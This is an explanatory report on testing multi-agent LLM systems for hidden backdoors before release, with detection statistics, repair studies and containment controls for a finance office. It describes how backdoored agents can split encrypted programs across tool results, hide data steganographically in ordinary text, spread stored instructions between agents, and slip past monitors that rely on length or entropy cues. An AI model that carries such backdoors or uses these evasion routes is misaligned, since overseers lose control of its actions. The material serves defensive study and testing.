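| AgentDojo's detector on the full record of the run | 10 |
| The correct encoding | 50 |

A real defender would not know the encoding, so the last row is an upper limit, not a practical defence. Access to every message is not enough if the monitor cannot convert them into a form that reveals the harm.

In a sandbox, the office can also let the agents combine the pieces and watch what the resulting program does, without decoding it first. If the program sends out a decoy password, the network log will record it. A monitor on a live system would have to stop the program before it ran.

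Agents can also cause harm together through ordinary statements rather than a program. The billing agent might report a new bank account, the purchasing agent an urgent deadline, and the finance agent that nobody has objected to payment. None of these statements is alarming alone, but together they could lead the payment agent to send money to the attacker. Hu and Wang's monitor for assembled code scored below chance on a harmful instruction in ordinary language. For this kind of attack, the office should check the final payment against records that the agents did not write.

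Agents might also hide signals in natural-sounding text. *Detecting collusion through multi-agent interpretability* proposes detecting this with probes on the agents' activations, but the office could not use them on the billing agent without access to its weights.

### How early a detector can notice the pieces

An attack divided among several agents is easier to detect if its pieces stand out. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry, Hu and Wang, 2026) measures how early a detector can detect those pieces.

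In the test system, a manager agent divided each task among three other agents. Four poisoned tools returned genuine results, but each added a piece of an encrypted program to the end. After the run, a component outside the agents collected the pieces, decrypted them and ran the program. The team used five open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. It also used two sets of tools, one for searching a company database and one for weather, news and geography.

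The detector is a classifier that computes statistics from the run so far, such as the entropy of the tool results (here, how unpredictable their characters are). The team set the threshold to allow about 1% false alarms on runs without hidden code.

| What happened in the run | Number of runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden code arrived | 1,101 | 1.1% |
| Pieces arrived, but the program never ran | 553 | About 80% |
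| The program was assembled and ran | 428 | 99.5% |

In the completed attacks, the first alarm came a median of twelve steps before the end of the run. The program could execute only after the agents had finished, so there was time to stop it. But the detector almost never raised an alarm before the first piece arrived, so the long warning time partly reflects how early the attacks began, usually in the opening step.

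The team counts runs in the middle row as safe because the attack failed, so alarms on them count as false and the false alarm rate across all safe runs is 27.6%. The 80% is calculated from that figure and the 1.1%. For screening, the alarms in the middle row are correct, because the office wants to know about a poisoned tool even when the attack fails.

The middle row also shows that a harmless ending is poor evidence that the tools are clean, because more than half of the runs with hidden code failed to complete the attack. The completion rate varied with the model and tools. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 84% of the runs with hidden code completed the attack when the agents used the weather, news and geography tools, but only 19% did when they searched the database.

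### What the detector relies on

Encrypted text stands out in ordinary tool results. To test how much the detector relied on this, Fernandez Arias and colleagues rewrote the recorded runs so that the hidden code appeared as ordinary English words. They also compared the detector with one that sees only the latest step. The table shows the share of completed attacks each detector caught, again with about 1% false alarms on runs without hidden code.

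| What the detector sees | Encrypted text | Ordinary words, with length as a clue | Ordinary words, without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run so far | 99.3% to 99.5% | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| Only the latest step | 93.7% to 100% | 77.8% | 30.4% |

When the text was encrypted, the detector needed only a single step to detect an attack, so it was mostly recognising strange text rather than connecting the parts of an attack. Seeing earlier steps helped only when the text looked ordinary and the detector could not use its length. Even then, the detector missed more than half of the attacks.

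Length can be a misleading clue in other tests too. On R-Judge, a test of whether monitors recognise unsafe agent runs, Hu and Wang's classifier scored an AUROC of 0.940 from length alone. Its score fell to chance level when the attacks were as long as normal runs.

The detector also transferred badly between tools. When the team trained it on the weather, news and geography tools and tested it on the database, its F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate, with 1 being perfect) was zero. But its AUROC was 0.864, so it still ranked attacks above most safe runs, and its main problem was a badly placed threshold. A 4-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the raw text reached an F1 of 0.531 on the same split.

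General safety monitors did even worse. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe agent behaviour, flagged 91.8% of runs as unsafe. It classified only 25.9% of all runs correctly, whereas labelling every run safe would have been correct for 79.4%. The agents behaved normally throughout, so there was no unsafe behaviour to detect. Anomaly detectors trained only on clean runs also failed, possibly because averaging the statistics across each run hid the few unusual steps.

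Fernandez Arias and colleagues note that a backdoor in a model's weights may leave no such trace. The attacker does not have to send hidden code through the tools, because the model has already learned what to do. When the trigger appears, the model can make a short, ordinary-looking tool call. The date-triggered coding agents of Pallakonda and colleagues worked this way, so a detector that looks for encrypted text would have nothing to flag.

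### Using the detector before release

The office could still use a detector of this kind on staging runs, which are rehearsals of the complete system in the sandbox. Because the threshold did not transfer between tools, the office should set it using runs with its own tools, after checking that their results contain nothing extra. With a 1% false alarm rate, 125 clean runs would produce only one or two alarms.

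The office should then measure what the detector misses. It could copy some of the recorded runs and add harmless hidden text to the tool results, some as encoded characters and some as ordinary words. If the detector finds the encoded characters but few of the words, a lack of alarms is only weak evidence that there is no disguised attack.

During the staging runs, someone should trace every alarm to the tool result that caused it and compare that result with its source. For the invoice tool, the office can query the invoice database directly and look for anything the tool added. This comparison would have exposed the poisoned tools in the study, which added text after a genuine result, and it would work equally well if the added text were ordinary words. The comparison is harder when the tool's owner controls the data.

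A staging copy should also include every program that reads the agents' output after they finish, such as a script that archives their notes or prepares a report. In the study, the component that assembled the hidden program was outside the agents, and the detector had no access to that component, so a test that ended with the last agent's answer would not have revealed the harm.

The poisoned tools in the study added their pieces whenever an agent called them. A real poisoned tool might add its piece only for a particular customer or on a particular date, and staging runs would then reveal it only if they included that customer or date.

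### A perfect score in ten scenarios

*Simulation Study on the Proposed Multi-Agent Backdoor Detection System* (Arai, 2026) reports better results than any of these studies, with every attack detected and no false alarms. The system has a planner, an executor and a retriever, and a separate auditor checks whether their actions follow from their reasoning. The system also checks for trigger phrases, sensitive data in outgoing messages, suspicious addresses and unusually short reasoning.

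The perfect score comes from ten scenarios, five attacks and five benign. Even if the attacks were a random sample of real ones, detecting all five would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%, by the same calculation as for the finance office's 3,000 emails. Likewise, no false alarms in the five benign scenarios would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 45%.

The attacks were also easy to recognise. Three contained an obvious marker, such as the word SECRET in double angle brackets, and one of the system's checks looks for suspicious trigger phrases. All five attacks set off the same five alarms with a confidence of 0.99. By contrast, Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested their detector on 428 completed attacks and found that its performance dropped sharply when they disguised the text.

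Arai describes a setup with language models of about 7 billion parameters and a more capable auditor, but reports average times of 0.00 milliseconds for both execution and auditing. No language model can write a word that quickly, so the results may come from scripted responses rather than working agents.

A simulation like this can show that the alarms are connected properly and that the system blocks an action when one goes off. Because the designer decides in advance how the backdoored model behaves, the simulation cannot show how a real one would. If the scripted executor always gives too little reasoning before it leaks data, a check for short reasoning will always catch it. Arai calls the results preliminary and lists the lack of real deployments and the limited variety of triggers among their weaknesses.

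Two parts of the design are still worth borrowing. One is to use a different model family for the auditor, so that it is less likely to share a backdoor with the agents it checks. The other is to score how unusual a sequence of actions is:

$$A(W)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P(s_t\to s_{t+1})$$

Each $s_t$ records which agent acted, what it did and what it acted on. $P(s_t\to s_{t+1})$ is how often the second action followed the first in normal runs, and $T$ is the number of actions in the workflow $W$. If the payment agent acts on a message from the billing agent without the usual step through finance, the score will be high.

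The score adds up over a run, so a long normal task can score higher than a short attack. The office should divide the score by the number of transitions or compare only runs of similar length. The score also needs a small probability for unseen transitions, because otherwise one new but legitimate step makes it infinite. None of the alarms in Arai's ten scenarios came from this score, so the simulation doesn't show how well the score works.

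### An order for the tests

The office should first test each agent alone, because a fault is easiest to locate when only one agent is running. It runs the sandbox tests on the finance, purchasing and payment agents in turn, using scripted messages in place of the other agents. It can only hold conversations with the billing agent and compare the replies. These runs also show how each agent normally behaves, which helps the office judge the later tests of several agents together.

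The next tests cover pairs of agents that exchange messages or share memory. Four agents form at most six pairs, but ten can form 45, so testers of a larger system may have to begin with the pairs that can move money or send data. Each pair needs tests in both directions, because the billing agent might write a phrase that triggers a backdoor in the finance agent even if nothing the finance agent writes affects the billing agent.

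As in the single-agent tests, the office should check that the test condition reaches each model, because losses compound along a chain of agents. If each agent preserves a phrase 80% of the time when it passes on a request, the phrase will survive three steps only about 51% of the time.

The last test runs the whole system with its real permissions, shared memory and the programs that run after the agents finish. Testing agents in pairs cannot reveal harm that requires three agents. If the full system misbehaves but no pair does, testing the four possible groups of three may show which agents are involved.

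When a harmful action appears, the office restores the saved state and repeats the run to see how often the action recurs. It then replaces one agent at a time with a trusted substitute that has the same role and tools, preferably built on a different model family. If the action appeared in 30% of runs before the replacement and the replacement made no difference, nine runs in a row without the action would have only about a 4% chance of occurring.

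| Result of the replacements | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The action stops only when one particular agent is replaced | That agent causes the action or supplies something it needs | Test that agent alone with the messages it received |
| The action stops when either of two agents is replaced | One may send the trigger and the other act on it, or each may supply part of the harmful content | Replay the first agent's messages to the second |
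| The action continues whichever single agent is replaced | More than one agent can cause it, or the fault is in a shared tool or memory | Replace two agents together, then the shared parts |

Replacing an agent can also implicate the wrong one. Suppose a clean purchasing agent forwards a trigger word for word, but its replacement summarises the message and leaves the trigger out. The harmful payment stops, so the purchasing agent appears to be the one with the backdoor. To avoid this mistake, the office should send the original messages directly to the payment agent. If the payment agent still prepares the payment, the fault is in that agent or its harness, and the purchasing agent only passed on the trigger.

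The office can replace the supplier's billing agent only with recorded or scripted replies. If the harmful action stops when the office removes a certain phrase from those replies, it has found the trigger, but it needs the supplier's logs to tell whether the billing agent wrote the phrase deliberately or copied it from an invoice.

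## Deciding whether to release the system

After these tests, the finance office has some alarms, many clean runs and a list of conditions that never reached the model. Whether it should release the system depends on these results, how common backdoors are and how much harm a missed one would do.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose the office were choosing an open-weight model, and 1 in 1,000 such models had a backdoor. That rate is invented, because nobody has publicly confirmed a learned backdoor in any released model. The office runs Microsoft's scanner, which detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor, or 87.8%. Assume that it also wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, the results would be:

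| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Most flags fall on clean models because there are so many more of them. With a base rate $b$, a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}=\frac{0.001\times0.878}{0.001\times0.878+0.999\times0.05}\approx1.7\%$$

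A model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 7,800 chance of containing a backdoor. Passing lowers the estimated probability by a factor of about eight, but the estimate is low mostly because of the starting assumption that backdoors are rare.

The 5% false positive rate is a guess. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models in its test, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% ($1-0.05^{1/13}\approx0.21$, a one-sided 95% bound). At 21%, only about 0.4% of flagged models would have a backdoor. For most flagged models to have a backdoor at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09%. Showing that would require testing about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms.

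The 87.8% detection rate is no more certain, because it applies only to the kind of backdoor tested, which has a fixed phrase as its trigger and a fixed sentence as its output. Suppose half of all real backdoors are of another kind, which the scanner flags no more often than it flags clean models. A model that passes would then have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of containing a backdoor. If all real backdoors are of that kind, the chance remains 1 in 1,000 after a pass.

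A second check helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If it has the same error rates and the errors are independent, a model flagged by both checks has about a 24% chance of containing a backdoor. But two scanners that search for memorised strings will often raise a false alarm on the same string, in which case the second flag adds little.

The study of 98,380 public agent skills confirmed 157 as malicious, a base rate of about 1 in 630. At that base rate, and with the error rates from *MalSkillBench*, a flag from Snyk Agent Scan would be right about 2% of the time and one from VirusTotal about 26% of the time, so VirusTotal's flags deserve attention first.

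A flag can justify action even when it is probably wrong. If switching to another model costs the office €5,000 and a leak would cost €1 million, a 1.7% chance of a backdoor after a flag means an expected loss of about €17,000, so the office should switch. After a pass, the expected loss is about €130. At these rates, switching after a flag is worthwhile if a backdoor would cost more than about 58 times as much as the switch.

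The office cannot do this calculation for its proprietary model because nobody has measured how often its API and sandbox tests detect a backdoor in an agent like this one. The office can roughly estimate that rate by having a colleague plant, say, 20 different harmless rules in copies of the agent's memory and counting how many the testers find. The estimate would apply to rules of that kind and would be of little use for judging how well the tests detect backdoors in the model's weights.

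### After a flag

A flag in the sandbox stops the release, but it isn't an emergency, because the agent is already isolated. If the same model, skill or memory is also in use elsewhere, the flag is more urgent, and the office should restrict the live copy before investigating. Matsuoka recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and making shared storage read-only. These steps work even if nobody yet knows the trigger or where the rule is stored.

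The office next saves everything that made up the agent at the time, including the model version, prompts, memory, tool descriptions and logs. It then tries to reproduce the behaviour by running the same task perhaps 20 times with the suspected trigger and 20 times without. Suppose the harmful action appears in five runs, all with the trigger. If the trigger made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that all five would be runs with the trigger.

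That figure is misleading if the office tried ten candidate triggers and reported the best one. If ten useless candidates each have a 2% chance of looking convincing, at least one will look convincing about a fifth of the time. The office should choose the candidate first and confirm it with new runs. It should also try the trigger on a clean model of the same family, because the input may only be a jailbreak or a natural trojan.

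If the behaviour does not reappear, the flag may have been a false alarm, or the office may have failed to recreate the condition that triggers the behaviour. An easily replaced skill is not worth weeks of investigation. For a model that the whole system depends on, the office might repeat the original run exactly, with the same memory, date and permissions, before it decides.

Once the office has confirmed the behaviour, it replaces the agent's parts one at a time to find the source. Replacing the model would not remove a rule stored in memory, so Matsuoka advises rebuilding memory from records with a known origin instead of restoring the whole old database. Matsuoka also advises reinstalling skills from approved versions. The office changes every password the agent could reach and keeps other agents from copying the old rule back. It restores the rebuilt agent's permissions gradually, after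 new tests.

### Repairing the model

An office with no suitable replacement may want to repair the model. Reese and colleagues concluded that removing a backdoor completely is still unsolved, because the methods explored in TrojAI could reduce the threat but might not eliminate it. Two other studies from 2026 report more encouraging results. In both, the defender does not know the trigger, so they plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it through training, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

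Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether different backdoors work alike inside a model. For each trigger $t$, they measured the average change it causes in the activations at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts, $g(x,t)$ is prompt $x$ with the trigger added, and $h_\ell$ is the activation at the last token. All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type changed the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a nonsense word and a writing style, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8.

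Defenders can use this overlap by training the model to obey harmful requests that contain their own "dummy" trigger, then training it to refuse those same requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests with the unknown trigger that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not refuse after each treatment. CROW and BEEAR are earlier removal methods.

| Treatment | Trigger: random string | Trigger: Shakespearean style | Trigger: sentence structure |
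|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Training on ordinary refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning half of the adapter's weights | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| Quantising to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

BEEAR's best result came with a large drop in the model's score for helpful answers, from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy method slightly raised that score on Llama. On a Mistral model it lowered the score by about a tenth, from around 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2, a noticeable drop, although the team reports no substantial loss.

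The method's main weakness is that the defender must know what the attacker wanted. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove an unknown one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a backdoor to work differently inside the model.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tried the same idea on a tool-using agent that ran on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The triggers were the user's location, network address, language or formal style, and the target behaviours included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money.

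Planting the defender's backdoor alone erased the attacker's backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. The attacker's backdoor survived fully in about 15% and partly in about 10%. In the remaining 19%, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action instead, so a defender who stopped after planting could have a model that still responds to that trigger.

Training away the defender's backdoor removed most of the surviving original backdoors. When this training taught the model to ignore the defender's trigger and do the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it taught the model to point out the trigger and refuse, the rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. With the first approach, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

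An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, planting the defender's own backdoor erased only about 36% of them. After the defender trained its own backdoor away, 19 of 21 attacker backdoors had an attack success rate below 5%, but one still worked.

Unlike Iwahana's team, Huang and colleagues found no clear evidence that removal depended on what each backdoor was meant to do. The way they built their backdoors may explain this. When the agent saw a trigger, it wrote a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", and then carried out the harmful task. The attacker's and the defender's backdoors both worked this way, and triggers of the same type shared the same phrase. A real attacker's backdoor probably wouldn't make the agent write such a phrase, so it might have less in common with the defender's and be harder to remove with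 this method.

The team also looked inside one repaired model and found traces of the old trigger in its middle layers, although the agent now behaved normally. Later training might reconnect those traces to a harmful action, but this is speculation.

These results make repair look more promising than the TrojAI conclusion alone suggests, but they don't overturn that conclusion. Both teams knew the original trigger and could check whether it still worked. A defender who never found the trigger cannot tell whether the repair worked. An office that repairs a model should screen it again as a new one and keep every safeguard it would want if the backdoor were still there.

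With a proprietary model, the office usually cannot attempt this kind of repair itself. It can report the behaviour to the supplier, move to another version or change supplier.

### Changes that call for new screening

A release decision applies to one exact combination of model, harness and data. Matsuoka advises recording a hash or signed version of every part and treating any change as a new release for security purposes. The amount of retesting can still depend on the change.

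| Change | Why the old results may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or a new adapter | The new training data may contain poison | Data checks, weight scans and all sandbox tests |
| Merging models | The result is a model that nobody has tested | Checks on each parent, then all tests on the merged model |
| Quantisation | The agent will run different weights from those tested | Weight scans and sandbox tests on the quantised copy |
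| Supplier's model update | The office cannot see what changed | API tests with new saved replies, then all sandbox tests |
| New tool, permission or tool description | It may be the trigger, or give an old backdoor the means to act | Source checks, and sandbox runs that include the change |
| Imported memory, or a new agent sharing it | It may bring in a stored rule | A review of the entries, and tests of the agents that share them |

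Some backdoors become active only after models are merged. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore urge developers to audit models both before and after a merge.

Giving an agent a new permission can be dangerous even if the old tests were sound. Matsuoka cites AgentWorm, an experiment in which a message made an agent save an instruction in its startup file and pass it on to other agents. A filter could block the harmful command while leaving the saved instruction in place. The agent would appear harmless until someone gave it a tool the filter did not cover.

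Testing a new tool can take only a few runs. In the finance office's sandbox table, a new tool adds a sixth value to one of six conditions. Each new run can pair the tool with one value of each of the other five conditions, so five runs cover every new pair. Covering every new combination of three values takes 25 runs. These added runs aren't enough to test a change to the model itself, because it could affect the agent's behaviour under every condition.

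### Limiting the harm of a missed backdoor

No feasible set of API queries can rule out every backdoor, so the office also has to plan for one that it missed. Matsuoka analyses a worst case in which many agents carry the same hidden rule and later delete everything they can reach. Six conditions must all hold:

$$C=I\wedge D\wedge T\wedge A\wedge W\wedge U$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". The rule is present ($I$), it survives until needed ($D$), and something triggers it ($T$). The agent has authority to act ($A$), something valuable is within its reach ($W$), and detection and recovery fail to contain the damage ($U$).

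The harm must also reach many agents, and there are three routes by which it could:

$$\Omega=(C\wedge R_I\wedge R_T)\ \vee\ (C\wedge R_S\wedge R_T)\ \vee\ (C\wedge R_P)$$

Here $\vee$ means "or". A widely used model or skill may already contain the rule ($R_I$), or someone may plant it after release, for instance in shared memory ($R_S$). Both routes also need a way to deliver the trigger to many agents ($R_T$). In the third route, infected agents pass the rule or its trigger to one another ($R_P$).

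A defence works if it closes every route. Since $C$ appears in all three, preventing any one of its six conditions is enough. Otherwise the defender needs a combination. Blocking the mass delivery of triggers and spread between agents ($R_T$ and $R_P$) closes all three routes. Securing releases, controlling what anyone can write to memory and settings, and stopping spread between agents ($R_I$, $R_S$ and $R_P$) also closes all three. Scanning the model before release affects only $R_I$, so it leaves two routes open even if the scanner is perfect.

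Conditions $A$, $W$ and $U$ are much easier to prevent than $I$, $D$ and $T$. The office can prevent $A$, $W$ or $U$ with ordinary security measures, provided they operate outside the agent. A line in the prompt that forbids deletion doesn't count, because a backdoored model can ignore it. To rule out $I$, $D$ or $T$, the office would have to know that no hidden rule exists or that nothing will ever trigger it.

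In the AgentWorm experiments, running each agent in a temporary sandbox stopped every full infection in the cases tested, while the most specific written warning only lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. But none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

The office also needs different controls for different harms. Protected backups let it restore deleted invoices, but they can't undo a leak once a folder has reached an attacker. To prevent a leak, the office has to limit what the agent can read or where it can send data. Matsuoka recommends that no single run of an agent should have both unrestricted access to secrets and unrestricted means of sending them out.

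| Control for the finance system | What it prevents | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A program outside the model allows mail only to approved addresses | Sending the folder to an unknown address | An approved recipient may be working with the attacker |
| One agent reads the folder and another sends mail | A single triggered agent both reading and sending the files | The reader may copy secrets into the draft that it passes on |
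| Backups under a separate account, with one copy offline | Permanent loss of records | Theft, and loss of work since the last backup |
| A person checks new payment details against the office's own records | Payment to an attacker's account | The reviewer may approve without looking |
| The agent cannot change its startup files or tool descriptions | Saving a new rule there | A rule may already be in the weights or in memory |

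Even a short approved message can carry a secret. Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which models hid 32 bits of data in ordinary text and the receiver recovered them 87% of the time. Since 32 bits is only about four characters, limiting the number of messages would make it slow to leak a whole folder this way, but would do less to protect a short password.

Spread between agents needs attention in larger systems because a review of each group separately can miss it. In an example with invented numbers, Matsuoka supposes that each infected agent in one group infects 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a second group. Each infected agent in the second group infects 0.45 of its own and 0.55 in the first. Neither group could sustain the infection alone, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below one. Together they can, because the infection passes back and forth and grows by about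 9% with each generation. For two groups of this kind, the test is whether

$$bc>(1-a)(1-d)$$

where $a$ and $d$ are the rates within the groups and $b$ and $c$ the rates between them. Here 0.22 is greater than 0.1375, so the infection spreads. Halving both rates between the groups would reduce the left side to 0.055 and stop it.

These controls also make agents less useful. CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from steering an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantee in place. An office that finds a control too restrictive may add broad exceptions, so it should measure how many normal tasks still succeed under the control before relying on it.

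### What current guidance asks for

In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a series of control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. The Agentic Security Initiative, run by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, addresses similar topics.

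In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a response to a NIST request for information, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) assessed how well 16 security frameworks cover 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The OWASP initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and also led on system design. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office led on development and operation.

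OWASP's 65.3% probably doesn't mean that it covers two-thirds of the threats, because the same study reports that no framework covers a majority of any category. If the study's three-point scale runs from 1 to 3, as the reported averages suggest, 65.3% could be an average score of 1.96 out of 3. On that scale, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

The two weakest areas across all the frameworks were non-determinism (an agent behaving differently from run to run), with an average score of 1.23, and data leakage, with 1.34. Both matter for backdoors, since an intermittent backdoor can escape a single test and many attackers would want to steal data. But Nguyen and colleagues used a generative model to draw up their list of threats, and one certified professional did the initial expert review, so another team might produce a different list and ranking.

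The scores measure how well each framework addresses a threat, so a high score does not show that the framework requires a backdoor test. A framework could address memory poisoning by requiring access controls, without requiring a search for triggers. An organisation that adopts the NIST overlays or the OWASP guidance should check for a backdoor-testing requirement and write its own if there is none.

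Such a requirement could build on the red team or certification body that Reese and colleagues recommend. Matsuoka recommends testing the actual integration with triggers based on dates, languages, organisations, tool descriptions, the environment and several turns of conversation. Neither recommendation includes a number of runs or a pass mark, so each organisation has to set its own.

### A release sequence for a small system

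The finance office could follow these steps, in order, for its finance, purchasing and payment agents, which run on a proprietary model, and for its connection to the supplier's billing agent. Each step has one owner, who can stop the release.

| Step | Owner | Evidence to keep | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every component and question the suppliers | Purchasing manager | Sources, versions and written answers | A component has no known source, or a supplier will not give notice of changes |
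| 2. Inspect prompts, tools, skills, settings and memory | Security engineer | Approved copies with hashes, and a reason for each permission | Anyone finds a conditional rule or permission that nobody can explain |
| 3. Test the model through its API | Test lead | Prompts, settings and saved replies | A harmful change in behaviour reappears in new runs |
| 4. Test each agent in the sandbox | Test lead | Full trajectories, network logs and proof that each condition reached the model | A decoy leaks, or the testers miss a harmless rule planted to check them |
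| 5. Test pairs of agents, then the whole system | Test lead | Messages, shared memory and final actions | A harmful action remains unexplained, or an agent that can move money has an untested connection |
| 6. Attack the safeguards directly | Infrastructure manager | Blocked transfers, refused deletions and a completed restore | A forbidden action succeeds, or the backup does not restore |
| 7. Decide on release | Head of finance | Results, untested conditions and the largest loss still possible | That loss is more than the office can accept |
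| 8. Release in stages | Operations manager | Live logs, alarms and a record of every change | An alarm has no explanation, or a component changes without approval |

Before seeing any test results, the system's owners should agree on rules for which results would block its release. Otherwise, when the launch is close, they could easily decide that an odd tool call was probably harmless. If a test exposes a bad rule, they can change it, but they should record the reason and repeat the test.

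In step 6, a tester should take the payment agent's credentials and try to send money to a new account, mail a decoy folder to an outside address and delete a backup, so that the test does not depend on the agents behaving badly. Matsuoka distinguishes three outcomes: the agent recognises or refuses the attack, an outside program blocks it, or the system recovers without loss. Only the last two are reliable if the model has a backdoor, so the office should not count the agent's refusal as a pass.

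The head of finance makes the decision in step 7 because that department would bear the loss and the people who built the system may be too keen to release it. The head of finance needs an upper limit on the damage a backdoor could do. If the payment tool cannot send more than €10,000 a day without a second person's approval, and someone reviews all payments each morning, a hidden backdoor could misdirect about €10,000 before anyone noticed. The damage from a leaked client list has no such limit, so the office might not give the agent access to the list at all.

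In step 8, the agents could begin by writing drafts that a person sends. The office might then let them send mail to approved addresses, and only later let them make small payments. At each stage, the office compares the agents' actions with those in the sandbox. If the billing agent's supplier announces a new model, the office disconnects that agent and restarts its screening from step 1, while the other three continue with recorded invoices or manual entry.
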